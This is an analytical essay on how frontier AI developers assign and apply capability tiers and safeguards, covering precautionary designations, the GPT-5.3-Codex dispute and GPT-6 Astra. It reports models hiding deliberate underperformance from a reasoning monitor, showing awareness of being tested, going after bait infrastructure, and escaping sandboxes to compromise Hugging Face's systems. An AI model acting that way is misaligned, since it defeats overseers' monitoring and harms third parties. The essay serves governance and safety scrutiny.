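If safeguards are required only when a threshold is "reached", a developer that runs few tests is less likely to need them. Requiring them whenever the threshold is "not ruled out" gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly, because a small sample leaves a wide interval and makes the safeguards more likely to apply. However, some harmless models will then get safeguards they don't need, and their users will face refusals as a result.

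### Two precautionary designations

Anthropic made this kind of decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had passed the relevant capability threshold, as it could for earlier models, but it hadn't determined that the model had passed it. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4 safeguards for Opus 4, and for ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day.

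For Opus 4, the lower threshold was undecided and the higher one was ruled out, which is one of the six consistent pairs. Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise, so the undecided result was enough to require the safeguards, without any claim that the model was dangerous.

OpenAI first did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that specialises in programming, as High in that domain. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, and explains in detail why the company's tests couldn't supply any.

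OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It linked one benchmark to each skill and set a threshold on each. Doing well on all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so falling short on any of them could rule out High, but passing all three left a model's status undecided.

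Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of the three benchmarks, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all. OpenAI reasoned that this did not show the model had reached High, but that it could no longer rule High out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI was able to clear the earlier models because it treated passing the benchmarks as "necessary" for High, and this is the weak point in its reasoning. CVE-Bench, the benchmark for consistency, covers only flaws in web applications, and OpenAI calls it a limited measure of overall cyber risk. A model could be mediocre at attacking websites but excellent at attacking operating systems. Failing CVE-Bench would then be weak evidence that the model was not High.

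The scores were also close, at 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench and 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three runs out of 102. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High. If that judgment had depended on CVE-Bench alone, the two models would have been on opposite sides of the High threshold because of a difference too small for the test to measure reliably. OpenAI also considered the benchmark for complete attacks and other evidence, but an interval around each score would have shown readers how firmly OpenAI could rule out High capability for GPT-5.2-Codex.

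### Astra from 7 August to 1 September

OpenAI went from an undecided finding on GPT-6 Astra to a positive one in under four weeks. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal testing that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It published that conclusion the next day and called the evaluations preliminary.

OpenAI said that in the meantime it was introducing stricter security for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for model weights, the files needed to run a copy. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet these requirements. It monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and could interrupt risky actions. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations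 test the model.

Over the following weeks, OpenAI ran more automated tests and the expert trials against a browser and an operating system. It also held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher safety and security standards for them. It began restarting these runs on 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold.

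The later announcement narrowed the finding from "reached or undecided" to "reached". The kind of evidence also changed. A high benchmark score may not show whether a model could attack real, defended systems, but a working attack on one shows that it can attack at least that target.

OpenAI left Astra's interim status unclear. In February it had said outright that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. In August it listed controls for Astra without saying whether it was treating the model as Critical. In September it called Astra the first model "we are designating at this level", which suggests the designation began then.

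The difference matters because OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI was already treating Astra as Critical on 7 August, that rule applied, and a pause limited to work that fell short of the new controls was enough only if those controls met the Critical standard. If OpenAI was not yet treating Astra as Critical, the pause was voluntary. A sentence such as "Critical undecided, treated as Critical from 7 August" would have made clear which rules were in force.

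A precautionary designation can also start to look like a finding as a company repeats it. In the August announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had "assessed" earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold. It may have had firm evidence for some of them by then. But readers who remembered that OpenAI had only treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High couldn't tell whether "assessed" referred to a finding or to the same precaution.

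### Google's alerts and a threshold made of doubt

As a precaution, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level. A result below the threshold rules out the level, provided that any model at that level would almost certainly reach the threshold. If a model does reach the threshold, Google has to look more closely to determine whether it has also reached the level. In 2025, for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first cyber level but not the level itself, and said it was speeding up its work on safeguards.

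An alert gives Google more time than a precaution at the threshold would, but "alert reached, Critical level not reached" is still ambiguous. The second half could mean that Google looked closely and either ruled the level out or couldn't tell.

Google's level for stealth and situational awareness differs because its definition includes uncertainty. A model reaches the level when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. A model can therefore reach this level even when the evidence doesn't settle whether it would do so.

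This means that if Google isn't sure whether it can rule out the danger, then it can't rule it out, and the model has reached the level. "Undecided" almost disappears as a third answer, and there is no need for a separate precautionary designation because the finding already serves as the precaution.

The verdict now depends partly on what Google knows. A better experiment could move a model back below the level even if the model hasn't changed, and a badly designed one could keep it at the level. This is a sensible way to trigger safeguards, but "level reached" is not the same kind of evidence here as it is for cyberattacks, and readers can compare two models by this label only if Google tested both equally well.

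### Why Anthropic moved to risk reports

Anthropic had trouble with firm thresholds early on. Its first policy required a "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to keep models from crossing a threshold between tests. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin and that it couldn't confidently predict buffers with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

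By early 2026, the thresholds themselves had also become hard to judge. In February, Anthropic made only a tentative finding on whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If it had, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already worked around this problem when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The duty to report then depended on comparing two models, which is usually easier than judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

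Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy extended this approach. Anthropic explained that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models easily passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies might have helped, but stronger models could be available by the time they finished. Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution, but it thought its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to act. It also doubted that one company could meet the demands of the highest levels alone.

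Under the new version, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that are meant to quantify risk across all its deployed models. In them, it can describe risk as moderate or poorly understood without having to give a yes-or-no answer.

The main objection is that a threshold also marks the point where a company should stop. When version 3 came out, Chris Painter, the policy director at METR, warned that without yes-or-no thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. This is a serious concern even though Anthropic was right about the evidence. Replacing "reached" with an estimate avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide how high the estimate must be before the company acts. A third answer, such as "undecided, so treat as reached", would have removed much of the ambiguity and kept the alarm, but it wouldn't have solved the problem of safeguards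 that one company can't provide alone.

Version 3 kept some thresholds, and these can be unclear in ways that testing can't fix. In April 2026, Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for automated research, which referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant the first. A company with perfect data could still be unsure which meaning applied, so before asking for more tests, it should check whether its doubt comes from the evidence or the wording.

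In the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low but not negligible". This graded verdict is more informative than "threshold not crossed" because it makes clear that some risk remains. It is also harder to prove inconsistent. Without a published boundary between "very low" and "low", a reviewer can disagree with the rating but can't show that it breaks a rule.

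## Connecting tiers to safeguards and release decisions

A tier changes what a developer does only if the framework attaches duties to it. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sets out the duties for each tier in one table. Apart from pledges to support better public policy and defence, it comes down to this:

| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
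| Cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same |

The basic rule for any such table is that a higher tier never requires less than a lower one in the same domain. Otherwise a developer could reduce its duties by concluding that its model is more dangerous. If D(k) is the set of duties for tier k, then D(k+1) must include everything in D(k).

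The Critical entries in OpenAI's table break this rule when read alone. Their only duty is to halt, and it ends once OpenAI has specified the standard, even if the safeguards aren't in place. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model both during development and before release, so it clearly intends the Critical duties to add to the High ones. A careful reader will see that, but a compliance checklist copied from the table would omit the High duties for Critical models. Starting each Critical entry with "all High duties, plus" would fix this.

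Companies also face pressure to avoid verdicts that trigger heavy duties. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while competitors kept building. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. If a company accepts a verdict, people can still disagree about what the verdict requires.

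### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The Midas Project began such an argument in February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had safeguards against misuse, such as refusal training and a monitor for dangerous requests. But the Midas Project said the High tier also required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI didn't appear to have. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law...* (Nolan, 2026) reports the accusation and OpenAI's denial.

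The disputed entry in OpenAI's framework requires a High model to have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company. The entry has no condition about autonomy, but the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, does. One passage there begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and warns that models able to get around OpenAI's isolation and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy means a model can carry out a long series of actions, enough for a severe cyberattack, with no human directing it.

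OpenAI relied on that passage in the system card it published with the model. It wrote that its wording "is ambiguous, and could give the impression that safeguards will be required" for internal deployment of any model with High cyber capability. It explained that it had meant safeguards are "needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy".

The Midas Project reads the rule as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model in large-scale internal use that is High in cybersecurity. OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

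| High (H) | Autonomous (A) | Midas Project: H → M | OpenAI: H ∧ A → M |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no duty | no duty |
| no | yes | no duty | no duty |
| yes | no | safeguards required | no duty |
| yes | yes | safeguards required | safeguards required |

The readings differ only for a model that is High without being autonomous, and that is where OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Which reading fits the text

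The purpose of the rule supports OpenAI's reading. The table describes its safeguards as "risk-specific", and if the risk arises only in autonomous models, requiring the safeguards for other models would achieve little.

The rest of the framework supports the Midas Project's reading. Appendix C.2, which the entry cites, lists five kinds of argument that OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. If the duty covered only models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could hardly ever use this argument. No other domain's High entry requires misalignment safeguards, so the argument wasn't included for those domains.

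A separate entry on long-range autonomy also suggests that the cybersecurity entry isn't limited to autonomous models. OpenAI plans to respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High or Critical in any domain. If the cybersecurity entry also applied only to autonomous models, the two entries would largely duplicate each other.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said OpenAI should have either updated its plan before the release or admitted that it hadn't followed it, instead of calling its criteria ambiguous. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about AI safety, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule all along. But it explained that rule only in the release that depended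 on it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was clarifying its plan or making a new exception.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had done something similar in 2025, by Gallagher's account. Its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and justified this by saying that the model was designed for coding. The written rule had one condition, and xAI applied it with two.

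### When nobody knows whether the model is autonomous

Both formulas assume it is known whether the model is autonomous, but OpenAI didn't know. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had used proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

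The available evidence was mixed, so "undecided" would have been a fair label. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks with many stages. But in OpenAI's own network exercises it kept up complex operations well enough to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

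In applying its own two-part condition for the safeguards, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. A consistently precautionary rule would require the safeguards unless the developer had ruled out either High capability or autonomy. Under that rule, GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed them even on OpenAI's reading.

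Such a rule also removes most of the disagreement about wording. The two readings would differ only when the developer had proved that a High model lacked autonomy. Even then, the developer could probably meet the duty under the Midas Project's reading by submitting the same proof, so the burden of proof mattered more than the missing "and".

It's doubtful that OpenAI already had adequate safeguards. It had monitored internal use of its models for five months, but asynchronously, so actions didn't wait for the monitor's approval. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. It could have argued instead that the model was well aligned, since the outside evaluator Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception. Apollo also found that the model was much better at sabotage than earlier ones it had tested and warned that this may weaken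 safety arguments based on inability.

OpenAI could have satisfied a precautionary rule by gathering stronger evidence on autonomy, improving the safeguards, or keeping the model out of large-scale internal use. As worded, the disputed entry covers only internal deployment, so the last option wouldn't have delayed the public release.

### What was at stake under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Nolan reports that the total could run into millions, depending on how serious the noncompliance is and how long it lasts. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state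 Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action has become public.

In July, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, during an evaluation. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reported that some experts afterwards doubted again whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for internal deployment.

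OpenAI has kept to its reading. In September, it wrote that its framework required internal safeguards for GPT-6 Astra because of the model's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". Both readings require safeguards for such a model, so Astra didn't reopen the dispute. In its February system card, OpenAI had promised clearer wording in future versions of the framework, but in August its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work.

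If the dispute arose again, it might have less legal force. When OpenAI published its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it noted that the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so failing to follow one of them wouldn't necessarily break the law.

### One verdict, several duties at Google

Google avoids OpenAI's ambiguity by giving misalignment a threshold of its own. Once a model reaches the Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, Google periodically assesses the misalignment risk, including from high-risk internal use, whatever the model's cyber ability. The duties at Google's other levels still depend on more than the capability verdict. Suppose a model has reached the Critical level for cyberattacks:

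| Use of the model | What Google requires |
|---|---|
| Internal use or further development | Adequate security for the model weights, but no extra safeguards against misuse |
| Private release to a small group | Security, safeguards and a safety case, with the small scale counting in the release's favour |
| Public release, with no comparable model available | Security, and safeguards strong enough to make the added risk acceptable, with a safety case |
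| Public release, with a comparable model available that has weaker safeguards | The same test, but weaker safeguards may pass it because the release adds less risk |

Google exempts internal use because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. The exemption is narrower for the Critical levels on AI research, where high-risk internal deployment needs safeguards because a misaligned model could do harm without leaving the company.

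These differences are compatible with the rule that a higher tier never requires less, as long as tiers are compared under the same circumstances. A Critical-level model that stays inside Google may need fewer safeguards against misuse than a Tracked-level model that the public can use. A reviewer should therefore check that D(k, c) is contained in D(k+1, c), where c specifies the use, the date and the rival models available.

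### Counting what rivals have released

A marginal-risk approach judges a release by the risk it adds to what is already available. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use a hypothetical model, Larch, for an attack, and 5% get past its safeguards. If no comparable model is public, releasing Larch gives 50 attackers a year an ability they lacked.

Suppose a rival has released an equally capable model, half of the attackers get past that model's safeguards, and success with one model doesn't affect the odds with the other. Then 500 attackers already have the ability, and only 5% of the other 500, or 25 people, would gain it from Larch. Larch's developer could weaken its safeguards until 10% got through, and that number would rise only to 50. Stricter safeguards would stop few attacks and would get in the way of legitimate users, including defenders.

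But every developer can make the same calculation. If three of them release such models in turn, each with a 10% failure rate, they add 50, 45 and about 41 attackers. Each release stays within a limit of 50, but the total rises from 500 to about 636. The developer with the weakest safeguards effectively lowers the standard for the others.

OpenAI tries to prevent this. It may reduce its requirements only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google's acceptance rules don't require a public acknowledgment, and they allow security to count as adequate if it matches that of similar models.

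OpenAI's protection has a gap, though. Elsewhere in its framework, the risk from other companies' models is a factor that the Safety Advisory Group considers for every deployment, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce when it does so. Outsiders can't tell at what point this consideration becomes an adjustment that OpenAI must disclose.

Google also argues that some protections have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Guarding one company's model achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere. That is reasonable when several companies have similar models, but it doesn't justify weak security at a company that is ahead. For the AI research levels, Google leaves rivals' models out of the factors it lists for judging deployment safeguards, which makes sense because a rival's badly controlled model doesn't make Google's own model any safer to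 run.

### How Astra could be Critical and released

OpenAI defended the release of GPT-6 Astra by arguing that the model's own safeguards were enough, not by pointing to weaker rivals. The framework requires any Critical model that is released to have adequate safeguards (C ∧ R → S, in the earlier notation). It doesn't forbid releasing a Critical model (C → ¬R), and no other tier bars release by itself either. "Critical" and "released" are therefore consistent if the safeguards are adequate.

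Before 2025, OpenAI reran its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, which mixed the question of capability with that of safeguards. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed and assesses how well each safeguard works. Astra's exploits against a browser and an operating system supported the capability verdict. The release verdict required other evidence about whether malicious users could access those abilities and whether the model might use them without authorisation.

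On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI built the set from attacks on earlier models. The system card reports that four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but that OpenAI's own searches found new ones that produced help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against them.

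Restricted access shows especially clearly how capability differs from residual risk. When asked to build proof-of-concept exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI gives to approved defenders. The model is Critical in both settings. The safety case for public access can rely on the model's refusals, but for defenders it has to rely much more on identity checks, account security and monitoring.

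To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left surrounding infrastructure open as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

That monitor has serious limits. It is asynchronous, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it can't automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's API. Astra is also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. In one test, OpenAI told both models to underperform and hide it. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all such cases for Sol but fewer than 11% for Astra.

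In February, OpenAI considered asynchronous monitoring inadequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. Its decision to rely on such monitoring in September is consistent with that judgement, because the newer monitor can stop a task and OpenAI treats it as a second layer of protection behind alignment. But this means OpenAI relies heavily on the alignment tests. In simulated internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its good behaviour may be partly a response to the tests.

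Outsiders also cannot compare the safeguards with a published Critical standard, because the framework's appendix gives examples only for High. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it declared Astra Critical without publishing that update first. It released a summary of Astra's Safeguards Report and withheld details that could help attackers.

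## Keeping tiers consistent across models, versions and frameworks

OpenAI declared Astra Critical after testing it directly, but developers don't test every model this way. For a smaller or cheaper model, they often infer part of the tier assessment from a model they have already examined. Monotonicity determines which of these inferences are sound. If Astra is at least as capable as Larch, ruling out a tier for Astra also rules it out for Larch, and showing that Larch has reached a tier also shows that Astra has.

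In September 2026, OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. Sol was under every Critical threshold, so Luna should be too if a model that is weaker on the High tests is also weaker on the Critical ones. That isn't obvious, because the High tests cover laboratory troubleshooting while the Critical tests cover biological design, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

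The scores that OpenAI published for three other models allow a partial check.

| Test for Critical | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of virus shells | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Cell entry | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

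Astra beat GPT-6 Sol on all four High tests if both models' refusals count as successes, but that order holds on only two of the four Critical tests. GPT-6 Sol leads on the other two, by 0.006 on packaging and 0.013 on cell entry.

Those leads are small enough to be chance. OpenAI ran the cell-entry test on two versions of Astra, one of which almost never refuses, and their scores differed by 0.03. Still, the table gives little evidence that one ranking holds across both sets of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three models, has the best score on virus evolution.

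Luna's verdict doesn't depend on the ranking holding exactly. To reach a Critical threshold, Luna would have to beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.07 on packaging, 0.30 on protein function, 0.32 on cell entry or 1.95 on virus evolution. The largest differences among the three tested models are 0.006, 0.127, 0.033 and 1.55, respectively. Skipping the tests for Luna was therefore reasonable, though the margin on virus evolution is thin. A developer could make this a rule and infer a rule-out only if the stronger model is below the threshold by more than the largest gap seen between comparable models.

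Refusals could also distort the comparison. Luna refused 4.2% of harmless biology prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1%, so Luna's raw scores could be lower partly because it refuses more. If OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the comparison is more reliable, because Luna's scores were lower even though refusing would have raised them.

### Longer chains of inference

The inference is better supported in cybersecurity, where the two tiers draw on similar skills. In July, OpenAI ruled out Critical for GPT-5.6 Sol and applied the same conclusion to GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, two smaller models that had done worse on hacking exercises. In September, the models also ranked in the same order on a test of finding flaws and a test of exploiting them, with Astra first, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

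In July, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but that the less capable Terra and Luna "do reach our High threshold". If the weaker models reach High, Sol does too, so OpenAI should have presented Sol's High label as a finding as well.

An inference is more fragile when it rests on another inference. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol below Critical in cybersecurity after automated tests showed it to be about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol had relied on an evaluation involving long attempts to attack real software, which OpenAI had retired by September. If OpenAI revised its verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have to reconsider its verdicts on at least four other models. It could make this easier by recording, next to each inferred verdict, the model it depends on.

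Google has a good way to keep such chains short. It compares a new version with the last one that had a full capability assessment, not with the version just before it. Small gains across versions therefore add up, and can trigger a new assessment even if none would have done so alone.

A developer also has to be clear about which model it means. In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna under the same names. It distinguishes the versions by month because some products still used the July ones. OpenAI treats both the July and August versions as High in biology and cybersecurity, so the shared names did not lead to contradictory tiers. But in September it noted that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions, so "below GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either release.

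### When the tests change

A model's tier can also appear to change because the developer has changed the tests. Before Astra's release, OpenAI retired two of its three Critical biology tests and added three new ones. It ran both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the new tests, so readers could compare the two models and see that the earlier verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol still stood. It also reported results on the retired tests a final time. Astra scored 0% on one, against a threshold of 30%, and 11% on the other, against a threshold of 90%.

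The new thresholds are less settled than the scores. OpenAI set them using internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts, said that doing so was difficult for these tasks, and expects to revise them. It had started work on the replacements before it began testing Astra, so it is less likely to have chosen the thresholds to suit the results. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing the date it fixed each threshold.

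Replacing an easy test with challenges that an old model rarely solved is a sensible way to measure newer models, but it can make the old one look worse than it is. For its July hacking exercises, OpenAI picked 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. Suppose Larch has a 50% chance of solving each of 800 challenges and tries each one three times. By luck alone, it will fail all three attempts on about 100 of them. On a test made from those 100, Larch would score 0% using the original runs and about 50% using new ones. Developers should therefore re-score the old model with fresh runs.

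GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the harder set. By September, OpenAI had retired that set too, along with CVE-Bench, the other of its two tests for High in cybersecurity. The benchmarks it now relies on include three that it listed in July as "informational", with no threshold for either tier. Outsiders therefore have less evidence for checking whether a weak model such as GPT-6 Luna belongs in High.

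Scoring rules can change while a test keeps its name. In July, OpenAI scored each flaw in ExploitBench by the share of 16 milestones that the model reached. Since September, a model that gains full control gets credit for all 16. A model that gained full control but showed only 12 of the milestones would have gone from 75% to 100% on that flaw without improving. OpenAI disclosed the change and said it raised scores slightly.

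Google may raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it. This is legitimate when the alert goes off so early that it gives little useful warning, even though it looks like loosening the standard to fit the model. Google may also adjust the threshold when progress is so fast that the safety buffer has become too small.

The risk comes from raising the threshold repeatedly. Suppose a model scores 52 against an alert threshold of 50, and Google decides that the Critical level is still distant and raises the threshold to 60. The next model scores 62, and Google raises the threshold again for the same reason. Nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to the Critical level, so each increase depends on a judgement that could be wrong in the same way as the last. Google could guard against this by requiring evidence from outside the test before each increase and by keeping the first alert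 on the record.

### When a tier may fall

Developers can legitimately lower a model's capability tier when they learn something new about the model or openly redefine the tier. Other changes should not affect the capability tier.

| What changed | May the model's capability tier fall? |
|---|---|
| A better study shows that the model lacks the ability | Yes, if it accounts for the earlier results |
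| Testers find that a test was contaminated or leaked its answers | Yes, if the other evidence doesn't support the tier |
| The developer redefines the tier | Yes, if it applies the new definition to every current model and publishes the old labels beside the new ones |
| The developer retires a test | No |
| A stronger model appears | No |
| The developer improves the safeguards | No, although residual risk may fall |

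How much evidence a developer needs to remove a label depends on why the model received it. The developer can remove a precautionary label, such as Astra's in biology, once it rules out that the model meets the threshold. Astra's Critical label in cybersecurity is harder to remove because it rests on working exploits, and later failures wouldn't invalidate that evidence.

The definition should also use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's definition of High in biology compares models with the tools available in 2021. If it used today's tools instead, a model could drop out of High merely because rival models had become equally helpful. The lowest cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a moving baseline, because it covers help "equivalent to publicly available resources".

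After each change, a developer needs to re-score only the models that people still use and any model that supports an inferred verdict. The others can keep their old labels, with the date and test version attached, because re-scoring them each time would be expensive and mostly pointless.

### One score below two thresholds

A developer can describe the same result differently within a single document. One of OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement uses 41 real bugs that came up in its research experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. In the main text of Astra's system card, OpenAI describes the score as "below our indicative threshold for High capability". In the appendix, it writes that Astra "remains below the Critical threshold" on the same test.

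Both statements can be true, because a score below the High threshold is also below any higher threshold for Critical. But someone who read only the appendix passage might assume that Astra is High, because people rarely mention the Critical threshold for a model that hasn't reached High. The wording is probably a slip, since OpenAI states elsewhere in the card that Astra is below High in this domain.

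Developers can prevent this by naming the lowest tier that a model hasn't reached. They should also give the threshold and the uncertainty. With 41 bugs, the 95% confidence interval around Astra's score runs from about 63% to 88%, so "below High" would be a firm conclusion if the threshold were 95% and a weak one if it were 80%.

The card has a more consequential mismatch in biology. OpenAI introduces its capability findings by saying it "determined" that Astra reaches the High level, but a few paragraphs later it concludes only that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High. The safeguards are the same either way, but the evidence needed to overturn the rating depends on whether it is a finding or a precaution.

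### The Hugging Face incident as evidence

Incidents, as well as tests, can call a tier into question. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environments where the company was testing their hacking skills, and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Critics argued that a model rated High had done what the definition of Critical describes.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the argument some support. The models used previously unknown flaws and took "dangerous actions that no human directed". The novel-attack branch of the Critical definition requires a model to devise its own attack, and these models came up with the intrusion themselves when their assigned goal was to solve benchmark tasks. In its technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI called the capabilities "a critical shift in the security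 landscape", although "critical" does not refer to the tier there.

OpenAI kept its labels after the incident. In a post on 7 August, it still described GPT-5.6 Sol as High and said Astra had played no part in the intrusion. In a post on 18 August, it treated the incident and the early evidence about Astra as separate developments. Neither post compares the incident with the definition clause by clause.

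The critics' argument is fairly weak as a claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, because a different model did most of the damage. OpenAI calls that model Internal Model 1 and describes it as a research model that it never intended to release and that is "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced an exploit and copied some private evaluation data. Reproducing an exploit takes less skill than devising an attack, and models of similar scale can differ in skill.

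The argument is much stronger for Internal Model 1, to which OpenAI assigns no tier in its account. OpenAI can't dismiss the evidence just because many agents pooled their work and achieved more than any one of them could have alone, since it let Astra use up to 64 subagents in the trials that supported Astra's Critical verdict. The models' reduced safeguards don't matter either, because the tier concerns capability.

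A better objection is that the targets may not have been "hardened", as the definition requires. The agents found some working credentials exposed on the public internet, which made the attack easier. Outsiders can't settle this without a definition of "hardened". But OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra based on a few days of preliminary evidence. A successful intrusion into another company is at least comparable evidence, so the consistent verdict on Internal Model 1 would have been "cannot be ruled out" unless OpenAI had unpublished evidence against it.

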